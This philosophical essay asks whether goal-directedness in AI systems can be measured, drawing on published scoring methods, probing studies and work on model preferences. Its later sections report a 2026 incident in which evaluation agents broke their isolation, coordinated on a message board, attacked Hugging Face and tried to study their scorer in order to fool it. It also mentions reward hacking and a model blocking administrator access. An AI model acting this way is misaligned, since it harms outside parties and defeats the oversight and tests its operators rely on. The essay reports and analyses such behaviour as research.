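According to Nave, the centre still differs from a bacterium, whose existence depends on its activity. A cell's enzymes and membrane break down unless the cell keeps rebuilding them, whereas the centre's wires and transistors stay as they are if the power fails, and it can start again when the electricity returns. She concludes that only systems that must act to keep existing have their own existence as a goal. Her account is close to the organisational one that Mossio and colleagues defend, and it faces the same question of why continuing to exist should be good for a system.

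A supporter of the principle could accept the first option and treat goals as real patterns in Dennett's sense. A free energy model that predicted when a dog would rest its leg would be useful. But its value would be relative to the theorist's goals, and the model would give us no reason to think that low surprise is good for the dog.

### How far ahead a system looks

In 2024, supporters of the principle proposed a middle position between the two options. They grade goal-directedness by how far ahead a system's model reaches, which they call the model's temporal depth. A cooling cup of tea has none, because how fast it cools depends only on the present difference between its temperature and the room's. They accept that the tea is goal-directed in a very basic sense, since it reliably approaches room temperature, but it doesn't represent what would happen if it did something else.

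The person drinking the tea can predict that adding cold milk will save her from a burnt tongue. She can also take a small sip first, which carries a slight risk but tells her how hot the tea is. Her model includes her own actions as causes of what she will feel, so she can compare futures that haven't happened. In the theory's terms, the tea only minimises free energy from moment to moment, while she also chooses plans that minimise the free energy she expects. Evolution doesn't compare futures in this way, although it has produced many well-adapted animals.

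Temporal depth distinguishes the dog from the pendulum if the dog remembers that the bed eased its leg and goes there before the pain gets worse. It also avoids the old worry that a future goal would have to cause present behaviour, because the cause is a present belief about the future. Temporal depth comes in degrees, so it can accommodate bacteria and insects as well as people and pendulums.

But temporal depth ranks some systems very differently from Nave's account. The grid's control centre plans its reserves around a forecast of tomorrow's weather, so it looks further ahead than any bacterium. That makes it more goal-directed by temporal depth, but for Nave only the bacterium has a goal of its own. The two accounts may be measuring different things, since temporal depth concerns how a system selects its actions and Nave's account concerns what the system stands to lose.

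Predicting further ahead doesn't make the expected future a good one. A woman with chronic back pain may correctly predict that she will be in pain nine days out of ten for the next year. This is a long-range prediction of her usual state, yet she goes to the doctor because she wants to be in less pain.

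## Can the goal-directedness of an AI system be measured objectively?

Temporal depth is hard to apply to a machine whose workings nobody understands well. AI researchers have mostly started from behaviour instead. They want to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome, because many of the harms they fear would come from systems pursuing a goal too single-mindedly. For every measure so far, the researcher must first supply something, such as a candidate goal, a list of rival explanations or an estimate of what the system can do.

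### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turned Dennett's intentional stance into a formula. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right. Its behaviour is directed at a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its moves better than chance.

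The hypothesis has to allow for agents that aren't perfect. For every level of success the mouse could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. In the corridor, this gives a family M of models in which the mouse goes toward the cheese with some probability *q*, whichever side the cheese is on. The score comes from the member *m* of the family that predicts best:

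score = max over *m* in M of E[ Σ ( log₂ *m*(action | situation) − log₂(1/*n*) ) ]

E is the average over what the mouse really does, the sum runs over its decisions, and *n* is the number of actions open to it each time. The last term measures how well blind guessing would do. If the mouse takes the cheese 90% of the time, the best model has *q* = 0.9, and the score is

0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 − log₂ ½ = −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits

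MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are about 0.69 times as large as those calculated with base-2 logarithms. The same calculation works for other mice and for another candidate goal, being at the left end of the corridor.

| What the mouse does | Score for getting cheese (bits) | Score for being on the left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheese | 1 | 0 |
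| Takes the cheese 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 1 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but the hypothesis that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict it. More strangely, the mouse in the last row, which always avoids the cheese, scores as high as one that always takes it, because the formula measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. MacDermott and colleagues say one could make the score negative whenever the mouse does worse than chance. That would match how most people talk, but it would settle by convention whether someone who keeps losing wants to lose or is bad at winning.

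Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, so this measure avoids the problem that rescaling caused for the car owner. But the highest possible score rises with the number of decisions. For example, ten two-way choices can produce up to 10 bits. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. An agent with a longer task may score higher only because it made more decisions that could provide such evidence.

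Researchers who have no particular goal in mind can list the outcomes they care about and search for the utility function over those outcomes that best predicts the system's behavior. They have to leave out the system's own actions, because any deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to those, for much the same reason that the device that always presses 0 was uniquely optimal for some attributed world. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model with respect to the text it produces. The researcher's choice of outcomes keeps the measure from being trivial, but a system that strongly pursues something the researcher didn't list may get a low score.

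### Agent or device?

Beating chance is a low standard, because a simple rule that mentions no goal may predict behaviour just as well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two kinds of explanation directly. They treat a device as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent as something that chooses whatever serves a goal. Their test case is a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. If it is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes makes a mistake. They give both hypotheses the same probability at the start, so by Bayes' theorem

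P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [ P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device) ]

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable on the agent hypothesis as on the device hypothesis. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis did much better. In another case the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the agent hypothesis still did better, because few simple rules would have got the triangle there at all. A hundred random moves were judged 92% likely to be a device's, though neither hypothesis predicted them well.

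The result can depend heavily on what counts as an agent. In one run, the triangle set off toward the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of those moves under three hypotheses, so a lower value means a better fit.

| Hypothesis | −ln P(moves) |
|---|---|
| Device | 64.5 |
| Agent with one fixed goal | 92.1 |
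| Agent that may switch goals | 30.3 |

The triangle looks like an agent only if we assume that agents can change their minds. Otherwise it looks like a device. The assumption is reasonable, since people often switch goals partway, but the researchers couldn't get it from the triangle's path. Similarly, a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but the list of four goals didn't include avoiding walls.

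The definition of a device matters as much. If any computer program counted as a device, devices would include programs that plan, and the evidence could never favor the agent hypothesis by more than a fixed margin, however long the triangle moved. Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

### Ability and effort

A mouse that finds the cheese 90% of the time may be half-hearted, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities would allow:

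goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model manages 15.6 cm, and its measured abilities would allow 16.2 cm. Its score is the 0.6 cm it gained over random choice divided by the 1.2 cm it could have gained, or 0.5. If it were so bad at measuring blocks that 15.6 cm was the best it could do, it would score 1.

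In the experiment, the models could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement contained a random error of about 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, they only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used the errors from that test to simulate the towers a model would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

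They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and carried on without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did not make full use of its abilities.

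The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model rather than the task. The support for this is modest because they tested only eight models in one toy world, and they say that establishing it would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of settings. They also had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because these models often made up the environment's replies. The results therefore provide little evidence about later systems of that kind.

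The score is accurate only if the estimate of ability is accurate. If a model is careless in the short tests too, the researchers will underestimate its ability, and its score on the larger task will be too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones, which is plausible but hard to check independently.

They also test only the goal stated in the prompt. Training may have taught a model to give short answers or to finish quickly, and such a model could be fully directed at brevity while scoring 0.5 for tower-building. Everitt and colleagues compare this to the way animals trade off a goal against saving energy. The honeybees that flew home before their crops were full would also seem weakly goal-directed if we assumed their goal was to fill them.

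### A model's own map

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about where things are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of error inside GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small OpenAI model from 2025 that has long been behind the state of the art. The model had to reach a goal square, one step at a time, in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The prompt showed the whole grid. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times.

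The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and was 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress from training on text about games. One could equally say that it had a weak second goal of collecting keys, and we can't determine which description is better by comparing its moves with the shortest path.

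To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts information from a network's internal activity. The probe identified the contents of each square correctly about 70% of the time, and it usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions, though not exactly on them. They then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the map decoded by the probe. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

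That conclusion is reasonable but not yet secure. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid, so the decoded map predicts its behaviour slightly less well than the real one does. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred map to a single position for the agent and another for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, more of the moves fitted, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to fit one of them. Some mistakes would also look right on a wrong map by chance, because in an uncluttered grid two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal.

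The result also depends on when researchers probe the model. After the model had finished reasoning, the map probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. In a preliminary test of whether this information drives behaviour, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from an altered grid. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text, so a probe may be able to read information that the model doesn't use.

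A map does not show the model's goal either, because a model told to stay away from a square would also need to represent where the square is. The experiment takes the goal from the prompt and measures how well the model's behaviour and internal activity fit it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which describes a method for inferring goals from the paths agents take, explicitly relies on a similar assumption, that the agent behaves as if beliefs, desires and intentions produced its actions. Otherwise, the quantities the method tries to infer would not be well defined.

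### When there is no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind is objective. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property the system has by itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard first imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every way of moving through the maze is then equally good for getting cheese, so they say that MacDermott and colleagues' definition would count any mouse as seeking it. It wouldn't, because MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede this in a footnote.

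But a score of zero is awkward too, because a hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze gets the same score for cheese as one that falls asleep. Likewise, an AI system that would resist being switched off would score zero for that goal in any test where its actions couldn't affect whether it was switched off. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this, because they say that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent. The remedy is to run a test in which the system can affect the outcome, such as a maze with cheese in it. This makes the measure harder to use safely, but it doesn't make it subjective.

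Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse that also wants the cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be reasoning about it too. The diagrams behind the formula assume a single agent in an environment that doesn't reason about the agent. Methods from game theory can handle several agents, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the researcher has to specify whether the mice are cooperating or competing.

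A calculation can require a lot of computing power and still have an objective result, as weather forecasting does. A researcher could also fix the second mouse's behaviour, treat that mouse as part of the environment and measure the first mouse's goal-directedness. That would give a definite score, but only for a mouse facing that particular rival. If the rival learns, the score may no longer apply. This is a serious practical limitation for AI agents that deal with people and one another.

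### Cheese or cheddar?

The objection about fine-grained goals is harder to answer. The mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, protein, or relief from hunger. In Rajcic and Søgaard's general version of the problem, *n* statements describe one goal, adding another statement gives a slightly narrower goal, and we need a way to tell which of the two the system is pursuing. The same difficulty arose over whether a mouse's ears are for detecting hawks or sounds. In their AI example, a language model blocks administrator access to the computer that stores its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Different observers might say that it aims to block administrators, to prevent any change to its weights, or to finish its current task undisturbed.

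The formula can sometimes be used to determine which of two goals better fits a system's behaviour. Suppose a maze has three exits that lead to cheddar, brie and nothing, and a mouse always takes the cheddar. Blind guessing would be right a third of the time. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheddar predicts every choice, so cheddar scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The hypothesis that it wants any cheese predicts cheddar and brie equally often, so cheese scores log₂ 3 − 1, or 0.58 bits. If the mouse took cheddar and brie equally often, cheese would still score 0.58, but cheddar would score only 0.08. The higher score therefore depends on what the mouse does, whatever the researcher expected.

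This works only if the maze offers the relevant alternatives. If all the cheese were cheddar, the two goals would get the same score. For the language model, researchers would have to create situations where the three aims lead to different actions, for example by having an administrator ask for access that would help the model finish its task. They can always think of another distinction they haven't tested.

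The formula also favours narrow goals. MacDermott and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with a cliff along its top row and a goal region at the corner beyond it. The best policy's score for the real goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when they enlarged the region from one square to four, because more ways of behaving succeeded. But the policy for the larger region scored about 35 for the utility function that best predicted it, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the region. An agent trained to reach any of the four squares therefore looked as if its goal were to reach only the nearest one.

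Taken to its limit, this preference for narrowness leads back to the goal of doing exactly what the system did. Researchers can avoid that by restricting the list of outcomes or penalising complicated utility functions, but either way they have to decide how fine a distinction between goals is worth making. The system's behaviour then determines which of the remaining goals scores highest.

### One thousand networks

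Finding the goal inside the machine might avoid this decision. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, for example, train classifiers on networks' internal activity to tell whether a network is goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such methods can work in general, because networks that work quite differently inside can pursue the same goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clouds of points, but the clouds were in different places. They then used probes to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for reliable statistics, both a simple probe and a more flexible one did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

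The experiment is too narrow to support such a general conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so unless the same boundary happened to solve both tasks, anyone could find out which task a network had learned by running it on a few points from each. The information was therefore in the weights, but the probe failed to extract it. Information is also especially hard to extract from raw weights. If a network has a middle layer, the units in that layer can appear in any order without changing what the network does, so two networks that behave identically can have very different lists of weights. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probe may be at fault, but they think this is less likely because both kinds of probe failed.

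Sorting points also may not be a goal in the sense that matters, because these networks take an input and return a label. They don't act over several steps, meet obstacles or recover from them.

Arghal and colleagues had more success with a probe that they trained and tested on a single model's activity rather than its weights. Their result shows that researchers can recover some information relevant to a goal, which counts against any claim that models contain no such information. But they used the probe to look for the position of a goal square that the prompt had already identified, and it might well fail on another model. Rajcic and Søgaard's warning about different arrangements therefore still applies to anyone hoping for one detector that works on the goals of every AI system.

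They have another reason to doubt that a system's internals can fully explain its goal-directedness. A mouse may learn to look for yellow things and find cheese that way. A perfect reading of its brain would show that it looks for yellow things, but we would still have to look at its surroundings to explain why it so often ends up with cheese.

### Is a frame like a point of view?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from goals to agency as a whole. They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

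The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or as part of the world. For an AI agent, the boundary might enclose only the language model, or also its tools and the program that runs it. If that program made the model measure every block ten times, the combined system might do well on Everitt and colleagues' test even though the model alone did badly. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables go into a causal diagram. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an earlier method finds an agent in one diagram of their mouse but not in another diagram of the same situation. A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes but always follows the same rule, so whether it is adaptive depends on whether a change of output is enough or the rule itself must change.

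Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. A choice can be open even when some options are better than others. For example, drawing a boundary through the middle of a thermostat, with the sensor outside and the switch inside, would make its behaviour harder to explain. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames, but they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible and have not yet defined a frame precisely.

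Dependence on a frame may not make a measure of goal-directedness any less objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the worry that goals are only interpretations by saying that a measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Velocity is also relative to a frame, as in the example of the passenger walking through a train, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion.

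Much of the comparison holds. Once researchers have specified the goal, the outcomes and the environment, the mouse that takes the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits whoever does the calculation, and a researcher who expected 0.9 bits would be wrong. The score is also relative to the goal, so one researcher can say that a mouse scores 1 for cheese and another that it scores 0 for being on the left without contradicting each other.

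People using the same stated frame can still disagree if applying it takes judgement. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which rates how self-directed AI systems are, reports scores from one rater per system and describes them as provisional. In one case, the rater was the system's developer. We won't know whether raters would agree until several people have rated the same systems independently.

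Velocities in different frames can also be converted into one another in a way that goal scores can't. If you know the passenger's and the train's velocities relative to the track, you can work out the passenger's velocity relative to the carriage. You can infer much less about a mouse's score for being on the left from its score for cheese. The mouse that always goes left and the mouse that chooses at random both score 0 for cheese, but for being on the left they score 1 and 0. To convert one score into another, you need to know what the mouse does in each situation. That behaviour doesn't depend on any candidate goal, and anyone can use it, together with a description of the environment, to calculate the score for any goal.

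Goals, unlike frames of reference, can also be tested against each other, which helps researchers measure them. The passenger can be described correctly relative to either the carriage or the track, but "cheese" and "cheddar" are rival predictions about what the mouse will do next, and researchers can test them in conditions the mouse hasn't met before. MacDermott and colleagues think such tests might separate true goals from spurious ones that happen to fit in one setting. Their own score doesn't yet do this, because it applies to the conditions under which researchers watched the system. Two nearly identical agents can also get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of a maze.

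The comparison with velocity therefore supports objective measurement of how well a system's behaviour fits a stated goal, but not the idea that one of those goals is the system's own. A physicist doesn't need to find the passenger's true velocity, but people who worry about an AI system often want to know what goal it really has. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades a system's purpose from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 4, for "endogenous, self-directed agency across contexts". Researchers can check whether a system sticks to a goal when someone tries to distract it, but this doesn't show that the goal is endogenous, because a system could stick just as firmly to a goal that someone else had given it.

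## When is it justified to say that an AI system has goals?

People who say an AI system has a goal may mean the objective engineers used to train it, the behaviour that training produced, the purpose its developer or user has for it, or something the system itself prefers. A system can hold firmly to a goal in any of the first three senses without having preferences of its own.

### One robot, four goals

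In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner used the example of an agent that learns to put away trash. To add some details, suppose an office manager who wants a tidy office buys a cleaning robot. Engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, giving it one point whenever a sensor in the lid of a bin detected an object falling in. The trash in training was always on the floor, so the robot learned to pick up small objects from the floor and drop them in the bin.

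| Action | Earns a point? | Does the robot do it? | Does the manager want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning a crisp packet from the floor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Binning an earring from the floor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Binning a paper cup from a desk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tipping out the bin and refilling it | Yes | No | No |
| Binning a crisp packet when the sensor is broken | No | Yes | Yes |

The training objective, the behaviour and the manager's purpose all match only in the first row. No column shows what the robot prefers, and the table would be the same if the robot had no preferences.

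Turner's argument explains the last two rows. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens whatever computations led to it. Here, these are the computations for recognising, approaching and picking up rubbish. The robot never tipped out the bin in training, so reward never strengthened that habit. The robot keeps working when the sensor breaks, much as people still enjoy cheeseburgers when fat is plentiful.

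Turner concluded that we shouldn't read a reward function as a utility function, and predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value reward itself above all else. The prediction is less secure, because language models are trained on a lot of text about reward before this kind of training begins, and a system that can represent its reward might learn to pursue it. We can't tell from the training objective alone whether the robot would rather press the lid sensor directly or clear the floor with the sensor disconnected, but we could test it by giving it that choice. If it reliably pressed the sensor, it would be pursuing points.

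The gap between the training objective and the manager's purpose has a different source. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, says that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. The paper constructs a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads to severe misalignment. In the office, the manager wants the bin filled only as a means to tidiness, so a robot that got points for filling it could score highly by tipping it out and refilling it all day, leaving the office no tidier.

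### Do language models have preferences?

On the strict preference view, only the fourth sense matters to what is good for the system. Nobody can ask the cleaning robot what it prefers, but researchers have asked language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) inferred utilities from the preferences that models expressed. They concluded that the models have coherent value systems, which emerge in training and do more than repeat the biases of the training data.

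Researchers can estimate a model's utilities from its choices. For example, a model might pick a museum pass over a concert ticket nine times out of ten, and the concert ticket over a mug four times out of five. A common formula sets the odds of choosing one outcome over another at *e* raised to the difference between their utilities. Under this formula, the odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1 multiply, so the predicted odds of choosing the museum pass over the mug are 36 to 1. Researchers can test this prediction by leaving that last pair out when they estimate the utilities.

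Predictions of this kind are usually correct. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports fitting utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, with accuracy ranging from 92.1% for policies to 98.6% for religions.

But a program that always picked whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would score 100%, and nobody would say it preferred those outcomes. A system with preferences might well have a coherent ranking, but other systems can have one too. We would also expect a preference to affect what the system does. Someone who prefers one charity to another will usually work a little harder when the first one benefits. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reported a gap between the models' utilities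 and their behaviour.

That gap matters on most accounts of what a preference is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses philosophers who define beliefs and desires by a system's dispositions, or what it tends to do. Many of them hold that neither can be defined without the other. To find out whether an AI agent has desires, they would ask whether its dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Some philosophers add that a desire should also influence attention. Answers to forced choices are a small sample of these dispositions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a way to widen the sample a little, by comparing the preferences a model states with those it reveals when the same question comes with a concrete situation. But the revealed preferences are still answers to prompts, so they don't show what a model would do if its choice had consequences.

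A preference should also persist when the question is reworded. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model chose between every pair from a list of 15 countries, 20 times each and in both orders, for six traits and five contexts. This gave 63,000 choices for each wording of the question. Paraphrasing the question changed the model's preferences far less than changing the context, for instance from writing a news article to writing a Reddit post or a school essay.

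Other wording changes have larger effects. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied questions with no right answer, such as what to name a child. They found strong, reproducible preferences, but also that a seemingly unimportant change in the kind of question could radically alter them. The two results are compatible if preferences stay stable when a question is paraphrased but shift when the kind of question changes slightly. A defender of model preferences can add that people also express different views on Reddit and in school essays, though with a person we can usually ask which view she acts on.

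Stable answers can also be a bad sign. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), researchers reworded scenarios in ways that changed their meaning. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, but GPT-4's moved by only 0.42 and Llama-3.1's by 1.18. These models are now old, but the result shows that a model can give the same answer twice because it has missed a difference that people notice.

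*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation for inconsistent choices, that one model may contain several rankings. Suppose a model uses each of these a third of the time:

- tea, coffee, water
- coffee, water, tea
- water, tea, coffee

Suppose an AI system picks one of three rankings at random each time it chooses: tea over coffee over water, coffee over water over tea, or water over tea over coffee. Two times out of three, it will choose tea when offered tea or coffee, coffee when offered coffee or water, and water when offered water or tea. Each ranking is coherent, but no single utility function can fit this cycle of choices. If real models work like this, asking what a model prefers is like asking what a divided committee prefers. Anyone who holds the strict view would have to say which ranking counts, or allow one system to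 contain several sets of preferences.

A more radical objection is that a model's statement of preference means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain kinds of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If so, the output "I prefer tea" doesn't state anything about the model. The model's choices could still be evidence of its preferences, just as a bee's leaving a flower can be evidence of the bee's preferences without meaning anything. But the case for model preferences would then rest on behaviour, where the evidence is weaker.

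### What does a model keep up or correct?

A system without preferences might still have standards of its own. Some accounts derive such standards from self-maintenance. On these accounts, a language model has none, because engineers and power companies keep it running and its weights stay the same when the computers are off.

Winning's account is more promising because it requires only that a system sort its performance into good and bad and act against the bad. A coding agent does this when it tests its own program and rewrites whatever fails. But the user usually supplies the tests, and therefore the standard for good performance.

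An incident in July 2026 is a better example. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents ended up on a shared message board, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

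The agents developed rules for sharing their work. An agent could own a file, put a hold on changes to it, or veto another agent's plan. One agent asked the others for consent to email a researcher for access to data. Another vetoed this as manipulation of an outsider, and the first agent dropped the plan. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only after nobody objected. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead because nobody had answered.

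By Winning's test, the group had at least a rudimentary standard, since its members objected to some actions and stopped them. The agents may have learned such rules from human writing, but that doesn't matter on his account, because he would accept that even a factory that came together by chance could have standards. The same test counts against treating the agents' ethical remarks as standards. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one declined to take part.

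Self-maintenance is a poor explanation of the agents' behaviour. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One could treat the group as the system that maintains itself, as Mossio and colleagues do with a lineage of salmon. But the group was trying to pass a test that people had set, so if passing was the standard, that standard came from OpenAI.

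### Letting predictions decide

On the theorist's view, the justification for saying that a system has a goal depends on whether it helps someone predict or explain what the system does, not on where the goal came from. If an office manager thinks of her robot as wanting to clear the floor, she will expect it to throw away an earring she dropped, and will look for the earring in the bin.

A theorist who uses as-if descriptions claims only that it is useful to suppose that a system has beliefs and desires. Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind go further. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. For an interpretationist, the success of that supposition is all there is to having them. *Does ChatGPT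 Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) explains that, on this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. If the robot's goal is to remove rubbish, then binning the earring shows that it believes the earring is rubbish.

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to a puzzle about new names. Some people think of language models as cultural technologies that, like photocopiers, pass on what people have written without adding anything. Even a new sentence could inherit its meaning from the human text a model learned from. But when a model invents a name for something new, there is no earlier use of the name to inherit a meaning from. If the model has intentions, it can refer to the thing as a person would. An agent on the message board did something similar when it coined "RESETWATCH"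 for the group's effort to understand why their computers kept restarting, though both halves of the word are ordinary English.

Lederman and Mahowald stress that, according to interpretationism, a system can have desires without consciousness, great intelligence or any particular internal structure. One problem for this view is that any behaviour fits many different goals, depending on which beliefs one attributes to the system. An interpretationist can reply that most of these combinations of beliefs and goals explain nothing, but then needs a standard for good explanations.

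Comparing predictions helps when the rival goals are ordinary. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people converse for reasons. For example, we ask a question because we want to know something and think the listener may know it. Suppose a model correctly tells a user that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It may be acting as if it wants to inform the user or to please them. To find out, we could have a user insist that the capital is Sydney and see whether the model agrees. A model that regularly agreed with such errors would be a poor source of facts, however often it was right when nobody objected.

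### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

Wijk and colleagues had to choose between goals in this way when they explained the attack. They concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to find out how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, although an obvious explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

Their evidence came from the agents' messages and from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the text that each agent wrote to itself while working. Every agent had to break into a program using one particular weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer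 obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, and an agent could have got full marks just by submitting the answer.

This explanation depends heavily on the false belief. An agent that already has the answer gains little by stealing it, but if it expects a suspicious examiner, it has reason to study the examiner. The investigators could find this belief in what the agents wrote, so they didn't have to invent it to fit the goal. One of the main coordinating agents also seemed to lose interest in the attack once others had found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. Wanting to pass the test would explain that better than a general liking for hacking.

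The investigators also had an AI model tally the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason the agent gave | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared tools or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
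| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

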